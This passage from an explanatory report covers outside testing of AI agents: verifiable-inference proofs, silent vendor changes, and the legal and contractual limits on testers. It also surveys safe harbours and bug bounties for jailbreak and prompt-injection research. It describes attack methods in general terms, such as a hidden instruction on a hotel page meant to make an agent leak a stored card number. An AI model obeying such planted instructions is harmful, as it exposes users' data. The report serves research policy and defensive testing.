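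Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic so that the results are exact, which changes the model slightly. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model gives the same top-ranked token as the original 86.3% of the time. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A vendor would have to serve customers the whole-number version too, or evaluators would again be testing a model that nobody else uses.

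Proving every reply would be very expensive, but FlashProve can create proofs after replies are sent, which makes spot checks possible. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7–9% to the vendor's computing costs. If the vendor had used a cheaper model for 5% of a tester's replies, and the tester demanded proofs for 100 replies chosen at random, there would be a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) that the sample included at least one reply the vendor could not prove.

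### When the proof is valid but the agent has changed

Suppose the hotel agent's vendor offers such proofs and keeps the same weights from March to June, but makes three other changes.

Suppose the vendor deletes the line in the system prompt that tells the agent to ask before spending money. Under Solberg's design, a tester would notice the deletion, but only because the vendor has to publish its prompt. The design requires the customer to see everything the model reads, and the check fails if the vendor hides any of it. To keep the prompt secret, the vendor would need a system that shows only a digest of the hidden text and proves that the model read text matching that digest.

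The vendor also loosens a filter. A reply that the filter would have blocked in March now reaches the user. Its proof is valid because the model did write the reply.

If the vendor changes the search tool to list first the hotels that pay the vendor commission, the proof is still valid, but it does not show how the tool ordered the list.

In June 2026, Anthropic planned hidden changes to Claude Fable. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic stated in the model's system card that it would silently make Fable's answers worse if a classifier detected someone using it to develop advanced language models. Anthropic might do this by modifying the prompt, applying light fine-tuning or using steering vectors, which push the model's activations in a chosen direction. After a public outcry, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

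A proof tied to Fable's normal weights would have failed if Anthropic had used steering or fine-tuning, since both change the computation. It could have passed if Anthropic had changed only the prompt and the user could not check the full input. An evaluator who never asked about developing language models would have received only valid proofs.

To rule out such changes, a proof for a whole agent would have to cover:

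- which model the router chose for each request
- everything the model read at each step, including the system prompt, memory and tool results
- how the software picked each token
- the code and settings of the filters and harness
- every tool call, and the code of any tool the vendor runs

Sable proves one reply to one prompt, which Solberg estimates costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Proving a booking with 30 model calls of that length would cost about $1.92 and produce about 4 GB of proofs. Secure hardware might be an easier way to cover the harness and filters. Neither method can show that an independent booking site gave the agent correct prices.

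The proofs must also refer to the same commitments for everyone. Meta could have supplied a valid proof for every answer its experimental model gave on LMArena, and LMArena would have discovered the substitution only by comparing that model's commitment with the released version's. Solberg therefore relies on a public commitment registry that the company running the model doesn't control. Anyone can check an open-weight model's entry by recomputing it. For a closed model, someone has to confirm that the vendor registered the weights it actually sells.

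### Who would hold the reference copy?

A proof that hides the weights can show that they are the same in March and June without anyone outside the vendor having a copy. Re-running outputs and comparing activation fingerprints both require a copy of the weights. If only the vendor has one, these checks can find its mistakes but won't convince anyone who suspects it of cheating. A government institute with its own copy would be more independent, but each extra copy is another target for thieves.

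The copy could instead stay in the vendor's data centre, on machines that the vendor doesn't control alone. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recomputing results on several different trusted machines, which would be disconnected from outside networks and have their memory wiped. This design could check that a company runs only approved models and the approved software around them. Evaluators working inside the vendor could oversee such a system.

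A copy of the system prompt, filter settings and tool code would be easier to entrust to an outsider than the model's weights, because it is much smaller and far less valuable to a thief. The vendor would have to deposit a new copy after every change, and testers could tell from the deposit dates when the agent changed.

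## Do terms of service and the law permit outside testing?

Most outside evaluators get access to an agent by becoming customers, so they accept the vendor's terms of service. Those terms prohibit several common testing methods. Breaking them is rarely a crime in the United States, but the vendor can close the evaluator's account for it, and vendors have done so.

### What the terms prohibit

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover the Claude app, and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover ChatGPT for European users. The last column gives the June 2025 version of OpenAI's separate agreement for businesses and developers.

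| Activity | Anthropic, consumer app | OpenAI, consumer app in Europe | OpenAI, business and programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Prohibited, except where the law protects it | Prohibited, except where the law protects it | Prohibited |
| Automated use | Prohibited without explicit permission | Automatic extraction of data or output prohibited | Extraction of data prohibited, except as the service allows |
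| Getting round safeguards | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Competing products | Prohibited, including training AI models | Using output to develop competing models prohibited | Same, with a defined exception |

Developers who use Claude through the API come under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* instead. These also prohibit reverse engineering the service, duplicating it, using it to build a competing product, or helping anyone else do any of these things.

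Google's general terms, as revised in May 2024, prohibit two methods that testers use, jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model ignores its safety rules) and prompt injection (planting instructions in text the model will read), except in Google's own safety and bug testing programmes. xAI's 2025 acceptable use policy allowed only the company's official red team and people with its permission to try to bypass safeguards.

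The rule on automated use has the largest practical effect. A script can make 400 test bookings through the programming interface overnight. In Claude's app, the terms require a tester to enter each request by hand or get permission to automate. Entering 400 bookings by hand takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. Most customers use the app, so the terms make the more relevant test much harder to run.

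It's less clear what counts as reverse engineering. Asking an agent to book 100 rooms and counting its mistakes plainly doesn't. But OpenAI's European terms prohibit trying to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models. Someone who uses a two-sample test to show that a vendor has switched to a cheaper model has arguably discovered such a component, though that reading of the clause is strained and untested.

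Testers can also break general rules about accounts and usage. Anthropic requires correct account information, so an evaluator who invents ten customers to see whether the agent treats them differently breaks its rules. It also forbids sharing an account, so a team with one login breaks them too. OpenAI's business agreement prohibits configuring the service to avoid usage limits, which could rule out spreading a large test over several accounts.

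Anthropic's list of prohibited uses doesn't mention publishing test results, but one item covers conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate report that an agent ignores customers' spending limits would harm its maker's reputation. In the US, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 limits how a company could use such a clause, because it voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments, with exceptions for trade secrets and some other information.

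The same terms let Anthropic modify its services or end a user's access at any time without notice, so an unannounced update does not breach these terms.

### Suspended accounts

A vendor can suspend an account without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They give few details, to protect the researchers' anonymity, but write that Midjourney, which sells an image generator, did so most often.

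The film artist Reid Southen, working with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, found that short prompts could make Midjourney produce images very close to frames from well-known films. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this account is first-hand but gives only one side.

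Midjourney's terms also warned anyone who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues see this as an attempt to deter research into copyright. The clause appears to be aimed at infringers, but a tester who asks for a famous character to see whether the product will draw it could look like one.

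A suspension can ruin a study of silent updates in particular. If the vendor closes the tester's account in May, the tester can't repeat the March test from the same account in June. The tester also can't use the account for any other work.

In early 2024, only two of the seven companies the paper compared, Google and Inflection, gave users any justification when they enforced their rules. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic's 2025 terms also mention an appeals process.

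Fear of suspension can affect which tests people run. Longpre et al. heard from colleagues about an incentive to pick less provocative subjects, such as text attacks rather than images or tool use. That would leave agents less tested than chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it includes only people who went ahead with safety research, not people put off by the risks. They also note that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so a prohibited test didn't necessarily lead to a suspension.

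### Contract claims

A vendor can also sue for breach of contract. American courts normally award only compensation for a loss, and a few hundred prompts cost a vendor very little. A vendor that wanted substantial damages would probably have to claim for losses caused by what the tester published.

In 2023, the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports about hate speech on the platform. The suit was partly over how the group had collected data, and X sought compensation for lost advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed the dismissal.

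Other contract claims have succeeded, and a defendant can lose on the contract even after winning on a hacking claim. The data company hiQ copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that this probably didn't violate computer-crime law. Later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. hiQ had built a business on the copied data, so the judgment is a poor guide to the likely damages from a few hundred test bookings.

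The contracts favour the vendor. Anthropic's terms require users who break the rules to cover the company's losses and legal fees, as far as the law allows. Anthropic limits its liability to $100 or the user's last six months of payments, whichever is greater. A tester who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120 if a wrongful suspension ruined a $5,000 study.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

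The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It is primarily a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Smith (2026) explained for the Ninth Circuit that a company suing under the Act must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Practically every server on the internet is a protected computer.

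If breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised, companies could in effect decide what counts as a crime by changing their terms. Two researchers at Northeastern University, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, faced this problem when planning to test job websites for race and sex discrimination by posting fictitious jobs and applicants. The websites' terms prohibited false information. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, named after a colleague who began the case with them, they asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution.

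Judge John Bates ruled in March 2020 that merely breaking a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the Act. The researchers' plan therefore didn't violate the Act, and he dismissed the case as moot. A tester who invents customers to check a hotel agent for bias is doing something close to what the *Sandvig* researchers planned. But a trial court made the ruling, so other courts don't have to follow it.

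The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access. It described the test as whether the gates are up or down. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders, and not merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

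In a footnote, the court declined to decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorized, or whether a rule in a contract can too. Most vendor terms restrict what customers do once they have access, and after *Van Buren* such restrictions are unlikely to support a charge. A vendor might still argue that wording like Anthropic's, which lists ways people may not "access or use" its services, denies access to anyone who plans a prohibited test. The argument looks weak, since the rule Van Buren broke also concerned purposes, but the footnote does not rule it out.

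Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because a safety filter is a technical barrier. A vendor could argue that wording a request to get past the filter counts as unauthorized access. The tester could reply that customers are allowed to send the model text, and that its answer isn't a file stored in an area closed to them. Longpre and colleagues think vendors could use the Act against researchers, but they acknowledge that the law on attacks against AI models is complicated. A vendor would have a much stronger case if the tester made a hotel agent open another customer's bookings, which the tester has no right to see.

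An explicit demand to stop using a service also increases the legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to have messages sent on Facebook after it received a cease-and-desist letter. An evaluator who opens a new account after receiving such a letter may face the same liability.

The $5,000 threshold offers less protection than it seems to. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the trial judge counted the hours that Amazon's employees spent on tools to block and detect an agent. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of such work would meet the threshold. The Ninth Circuit didn't rule on this point. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court wrote that the Act's definition of loss focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files, so sales lost because of a critical report probably wouldn't count.

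| Test method | Vendor's terms | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests by hand, in the tester's own name | Usually allowed | No violation |
| Scripts that operate the consumer app | Often prohibited | Probably no violation, though *Van Buren* left the effect of contracts open |
| Invented customers | Prohibited by some vendors | Not a crime according to *Sandvig* |
| Jailbreaks | Usually prohibited | Untested |
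| A new account after a written order to stop | Usually prohibited | Serious risk, at least in the western states |
| Making the agent reveal another customer's data | Prohibited | Probably a violation without the vendor's permission |

### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy, as quoted by Longpre and colleagues, defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". The researcher must also try to avoid harming anyone, and must use the results mainly to promote security or safety.

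Hiding an instruction on a dummy hotel page to see whether the agent will reveal a stored card number is clearly security research. It's doubtful that the definition covers testing whether the agent shows more expensive rooms to people with foreign names, or whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Either test could make people safer, but neither looks for a security flaw in the usual sense. Longpre and colleagues had to widen the definition for their own purposes to include this kind of safety research.

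The policy also helps testers whose work falls outside the definition. Under it, breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself to justify a charge, and one of its examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites. *Sandvig* involved much the same conduct. But the policy applies only to federal prosecutors, not to state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can withdraw it.

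### Section 1201 of the copyright statute

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, added in 1998, prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Copyright protects software, so a vendor could argue that a tester who defeats its safeguards violates this section, even if the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't apply. A company can sue over a violation, and a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private gain can be a crime.

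Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. An existing one covers good-faith security research, but if the software runs on someone else's computer, the researcher needs permission from the computer's owner or operator, which an uninvited tester of a closed agent doesn't have. A 2023 petition asked for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI.

The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption in October 2024. The Register of Copyrights had found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't have solved them. Midjourney's closing of Southen's account supports this reasoning, since no copyright exemption would have prevented it. But the refusal didn't settle whether a jailbreak violates section 1201. A vendor can still argue that it does, and a tester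 can respond that making a model answer a question isn't the same as gaining access to its software.

The current exemptions last until October 2027, when the next set is due. To get a different result then, researchers would probably need examples of work that section 1201 itself had prevented. Such examples may be hard to find if the threat of suspension stops them first. Other proposals call for vendors to offer a safe harbour from suspensions and lawsuits.

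### The websites an agent visits

A tester who follows the vendor's rules can still break the terms of the websites the agent visits. Anthropic holds users responsible for the actions they direct Claude to take and prohibits using Claude to deceive anyone. Users also remain subject to the terms of any other service Claude uses. An evaluator who has Claude book a room on a real hotel site under a false name, then cancels the booking, could breach both Anthropic's terms and the hotel site's.

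*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the main American case on agents and other companies' websites. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to buy something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, and pointed out that its Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves.

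Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued, though she considered it a close call. She thought the Assistant probably entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and that it needed both.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Smith reasoned that the Act punishes people and companies that access a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool. The user accesses Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Smith resolved any ambiguity in Perplexity's favour because courts read unclear criminal laws narrowly. The court stressed that it was deciding only on the evidence before it, and that the result might differ for a vendor with more control over its agent.

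This reasoning protects vendors better than testers. If the user is the one who accesses the website, then in a test the evaluator is the one accessing it. The court didn't decide whether Amazon's customers are authorised to shop with an agent that Amazon has banned, but it thought it unlikely that Congress meant to make them criminals for doing so. That should reassure a tester who uses an agent as an ordinary customer would.

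The ruling also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision had weakened website owners' power to set conditions for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

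On 20 September, Amazon then began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves depend on contract law rather than hacking law. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The contract question in the Perplexity case remains open.

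Evaluators who use an agent as supplied can't prevent some of these breaches, because the vendor decides how the agent identifies itself and handles passwords. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. The block could also distort comparisons over time, since an unchanged agent might fail shopping tasks that it had passed a few days before.

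Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of computer-crime law would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. Website owners also have reasonable objections to testing. A tester who makes and then cancels 400 bookings at real hotels keeps those rooms from other guests for a while, and the hotels never agreed to take part. Testing on a dummy site avoids this harm and any conflict with the website's terms, since the tester writes them. But it can't show how the agent handles real websites, including those that try to block it.

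### Britain and the European Union

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised. Parliament wrote it without a defence for good-faith research, so a British tester's legal position depends heavily on what the vendor has authorised. A court would likely look at the vendor's terms to decide that.

Under the EU's 2009 Software Directive, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works to find the ideas behind it, and a contract can't remove this right. Such rules give vendors a reason to add exceptions to their bans on reverse engineering, as OpenAI does in its European terms. But customers of a closed agent never receive a copy of the model, so it's doubtful whether the right applies to closed agents.

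The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is more helpful to outsiders because it allows people to discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is available to the public. A tester who worked out a hotel agent's hidden instructions from its answers could use that provision as a defence against a trade-secret claim, though the vendor could still close the tester's account.

The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, demand access to them through APIs or other means, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. An expert appointed by the office can therefore test a model without the vendor's consent, but the Act gives other outside testers no right of access.

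## What would a safe harbour protect?

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI vendors to commit voluntarily to not suing outside testers or suspending their accounts for good-faith research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that month calling for such a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). This safe harbour would protect testers, unlike some proposed laws of the same name, which would shield AI companies from liability when their products cause harm.

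### The 2024 proposal

Under the legal safe harbour, the vendor wouldn't sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy (its published rules for reporting flaws). It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201 of the copyright statute, and waive any term of service that prohibits the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the vendor would make it known that the research was in good faith.

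Under the technical safe harbour, the vendor would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts that testers use for such research. It would offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent way to appeal account restrictions, and would reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised. It couldn't limit research merely because the results might hurt the company.

In return, testers would have to limit their testing to the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting them, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A tester who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it at once and delete all copies.

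Both promises would cover attempts to produce any behaviour that the vendor's usage policy forbids, not only searches for security flaws. The researchers think the most important condition is that the vendor must not be the sole judge of whether an evaluator acted in good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

The researchers suggest two ways to run the technical safe harbour. In one, a university or nonprofit approves researchers in advance and gives them access through its own account keys. The vendor can trace any misuse to that organisation, which is responsible for it. Meta has used the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for research on its social media data.

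The other way relies on appeals. A tester registers a plan with the vendor, including the account key, institution, sensitive topics and timeline. If the vendor's systems flag the account, staff compare the flagged requests with the plan. They can still suspend the account if they have doubts, but the tester can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

### Why testers need both promises

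A promise not to sue wouldn't have helped Reid Southen, the artist whose account Midjourney kept suspending. A vendor that made only this promise could still close a tester's account after receiving an unwelcome report. If it promised only to leave accounts open, testers could keep working but might face legal threats after publishing, so some would keep their results to themselves.

Longpre and colleagues also point out that strict enforcement deters researchers who fear losing their accounts from looking for weaknesses, while attackers look for them whatever the rules say.

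Registration makes silent updates and special treatment harder to detect, because the vendor then knows which account belongs to the tester. The vendor could serve that account an older or more careful version of the agent. Some existing programmes make testers even easier to recognise. Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, requires participants to open accounts with a special email address and put their username in every request.

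The appeals route could avoid this if a university held the tester's registration and revealed it only after a suspension. Until then, the tester would look like any other customer. In the researchers' sketch, the vendor holds the forms, which would have to change for the route to suit covert testing.

### What vendors promised in 2024

None of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues compared offered a full legal safe harbour. Google, Inflection and Midjourney offered none at all. Anthropic and Meta protected only security research, and each kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers immediately reported any prohibited output and used it only to document the attack.

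OpenAI came closest. After reading an early draft of the proposal, it extended its existing safe harbour for security research to "academic model safety research", although the researchers still found the scope ambiguous. This extension is the clearest sign that the proposal changed a vendor's policy. But in February 2025, several of the same researchers wrote in the Stanford HAI brief that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Many of these developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

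### What vendors offer in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now run several programmes for outside testers, some with large rewards, but most of them protect a narrow kind of work.

Anthropic's researcher programme gives successful applicants $1,000 in API credits but no protection from suspension. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, participants are not exempt from its usage policy, even when testing safeguards, and the company takes its standard action when an account's violations pass a threshold. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can seek an exemption through that employee. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2024 that access could depend on connections, citing researchers' strong impression that it helped to know people at OpenAI.

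Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization", so evaluators need the company's permission to test safeguards in these ways. If the company suspects a violation, the policy lets it warn the user, slow down their access, or suspend or ban them. Banned users may not open new accounts.

Anthropic's public bug bounty covers flaws in its code and infrastructure, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations. The company does invite people to report safety issues by email. As of May 2026, it promised not to take legal action against researchers who, "in our sole determination", had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticised much the same condition two years earlier. Anthropic also asked researchers not to tell anyone else about a flaw until it had confirmed the flaw in writing.

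In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty more relevant to agents. It pays for reports of text, such as an instruction hidden on a hotel's web page, that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. An instruction that made the agent reveal a card number on one attempt in ten would fall below this threshold, even though it would leak about 1,000 card numbers if 10,000 customers' agents read the page. OpenAI may also reward reports outside its listed categories if they show a direct path to harm and a specific fix. A finding that the agent books non-refundable rooms 4% of the time would be hard to fit into any bounty of this kind.

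Anthropic also relaxes some safeguards for vetted users. Independent researchers can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts the filters that would otherwise block some security work, though Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full. This helps researchers who use Claude to study malware, but it is less useful to those studying Claude itself, because an approved account no longer has the same filters as an ordinary customer's.

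### Reporting flaws that affect several companies

Security researchers have established customs for reporting a software flaw, but AI researchers often don't know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the 2024 workshop described by Stanford HAI that he usually reported a flaw by writing a paper and posting it online. A flaw in a model that hundreds of companies use through a programming interface may affect all their products, and the model's maker may be the only one who can fix it.

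At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure as a possible solution. It includes more detailed documentation of what a model is for, automated checks of reported flaws, and a process for settling disputes about whether something is a flaw. Such disputes are more common in AI than in ordinary software. Everyone agrees that a stolen password is a problem, but a vendor might say that an agent was right to recommend a more expensive hotel.

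*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and others, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, broad disclosure programmes that legally protect testers, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. For agents that change without notice, the most useful entries on such a form would be the date and time, the version name and the full transcript. A vendor that couldn't reproduce a failure months later could then check what it had been running when the failure occurred.

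### HackerOne's standard terms

In January, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, announced a ready-made safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). The company had earlier pressed the Justice Department for guidance on how the department's 2022 policy applied to AI, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also gives them a limited exemption from its terms and, if someone else sues them, will make it known on request that they acted in good faith. The statement's definition of research includes looking for any "unintended outcome", so it covers tests for biased hotel recommendations as well as for stolen card numbers.

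The statement doesn't mention account suspension. Anthropic, for example, could waive its ban on jailbreaks and still close the account of a tester who broke no other term, because its consumer terms allow it to end a user's access at any time.

HackerOne's guidance says a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and shouldn't withdraw protection afterwards. The statement itself contains neither rule, and each company chooses whether to adopt the statement. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but Anthropic used its own, narrower wording in its May 2026 bug bounty policy.

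The protection covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a travel company sells a hotel agent built on another vendor's model, the travel company's promise doesn't bind the vendor or the hotel websites the agent visits.

### The EU Code of Practice

The final version of the EU's Code, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, contains a stronger promise. Vendors that sign it agree not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. Closing an account over a critical report would presumably count as technical retaliation, so this clause covers both halves of the 2024 proposal.

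The evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the model, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the vendor's disclosure procedure. The vendor can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example if publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

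The clause is less clear about whom it protects. It comes directly after a commitment to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most advanced models. Vendors must publish their criteria for selecting these evaluators, and the protection seems to apply to the ones they select. An academic who buys a subscription may have no claim to it. The chapter is also about systemic risks from models, such as help with biological weapons, so a study of hotel bookings would probably fall outside it.

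| Promise | Testers it covers | Lawsuits | Account suspension | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Anyone who acts in good faith and follows the disclosure rules | No | Vendor makes reasonable efforts to avoid it and offers an appeal | After an agreed period, usually 90 days |
| HackerOne's statement | Good-faith testers who report to an adopting company | No | Not mentioned | No period stated |
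| EU Code | Independent external evaluators, probably only those selected | No | No | Delay of up to 30 business days, with exceptions |
| Anthropic's public bug bounty, May 2026 | Security researchers whom Anthropic judges to be in good faith | No | Not mentioned | After Anthropic's written confirmation |

### A journalist who publishes without warning

A journalist finds that the hotel agent often ignores customers' spending limits and publishes the story the same day. Under the 2024 proposal, the journalist would probably lose protection, since Longpre and colleagues list publishing a vulnerability without advance notice as a breach of the disclosure rules. HackerOne's statement covers only research that the tester reports to the company, but it doesn't require the report to come before publication. A journalist who sent the report on the day of publication could therefore argue for protection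 but couldn't rely on getting it.

Delaying disclosure makes sense for a working attack, because criminals could use it before the vendor fixes the flaw. It makes much less sense for a finding that the agent overspends, because customers who know about it can protect themselves by checking the agent's bookings, and nobody can exploit the finding to rob them.

Waiting is also risky when the vendor can change the agent silently. If the journalist reports the problem on 1 March and waits 90 days, the story appears on 30 May. The vendor could fix the agent in April and truthfully say that the story describes an old version. It could also fix only the journalist's examples. A better rule would require advance notice only for findings that would help an attacker, and let testers publish everything else at once.

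News organisations have reason to want legal protection. After the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued in early 2024 that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking, as Longpre and colleagues note. The Times was an opponent, not a neutral tester, but the case shows that a vendor may use a tester's methods against the tester.

### A tester who elicits dangerous instructions

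Another tester gets past an agent's filters and obtains instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The 2024 proposal would cover this because it includes outputs that the usage policy forbids. It would not cover posting the instructions online, because posting them would be hard to reconcile with avoiding harm to the public. The tester could still report that the agent gave usable instructions in, say, seven of 50 attempts.

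Vendors already pay for this work, on their own terms. OpenAI runs a private programme that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats its whole set of biological safety questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000. Its participants test through a free model alias that Anthropic says reflects its latest live model and filters. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. This gives Anthropic time to repair its filters, but the public may never learn how often the filters failed.

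A vendor's promise also can't prevent prosecution. In some countries, knowingly making a model produce certain material, particularly some kinds of images, is a crime even for a researcher. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, their own safe harbours, by statute or through a policy like the Justice Department's. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo to US policymakers, noted that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

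### A rival that calls its testing research

A competing vendor might send the agent 10,000 requests and publish a comparison of how often the two products overspend. This could qualify as good faith under HackerOne's definition, which doesn't automatically exclude competitors. Training a new agent on the transcripts wouldn't qualify, because HackerOne's examples of bad faith include reverse engineering, training on, or duplicating a system to create a competing product.

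The same transcripts can be used to evaluate an agent or to copy it, and the vendor can't see what its rival does with them. Under the legal safe harbour, conduct is therefore judged afterwards. If evidence of copying emerges, the protection never applied and the vendor can sue.

The technical safe harbour, by contrast, would screen out most competitors, because the vendor would consider whether a flagged account belonged to a recognised academic or research institution when deciding whether to exempt it. This could also exclude freelance journalists and independent artists like Southen, unless they persuaded a university or nonprofit to sponsor them.

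### Vendors' objections

Vendors worry most about misuse, since someone planning a fraud could claim to be a researcher when caught. Longpre and colleagues reply that the safe harbour protects only people who can show they followed the rules, so the claim would fail without a prompt report and a record of careful conduct. This is a good answer on lawsuits, which come after the event, but a less complete one on suspensions, because a criminal who got hold of an approved account could do damage before anyone reviewed it. A sponsor that answers for misuse has an incentive to choose its researchers carefully, but some risk remains. Longpre and colleagues call for more empirical study of this trade-off.

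Vetting also takes staff time. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications to its researcher programme in a single week and doesn't explain its rejections. If 2,000 people applied in a week and each application took ten minutes to check, the checks would take 333 hours, or more than a week's work for eight full-time employees. But these applicants want free credits, so a programme that offered only protection might attract far fewer. Universities could do much of the vetting, and an appeals system needs to examine only the accounts that are penalised. Anthropic already vets individuals for its cyber programme, so it evidently considers the work manageable for some purposes.

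The third concern is leaks of trade secrets or customers' data. Longpre and colleagues accept that admitting more researchers makes it harder to ensure they all follow the disclosure rules. However, a safe harbour alone gives testers no access that a paying customer lacks. A less scrupulous customer could find anything the testers could, and would have no duty to report or delete it. The concern is stronger when a vendor also offers testers hidden reasoning, internal data or versions without safeguards.

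### Stable versions, money and deeper access

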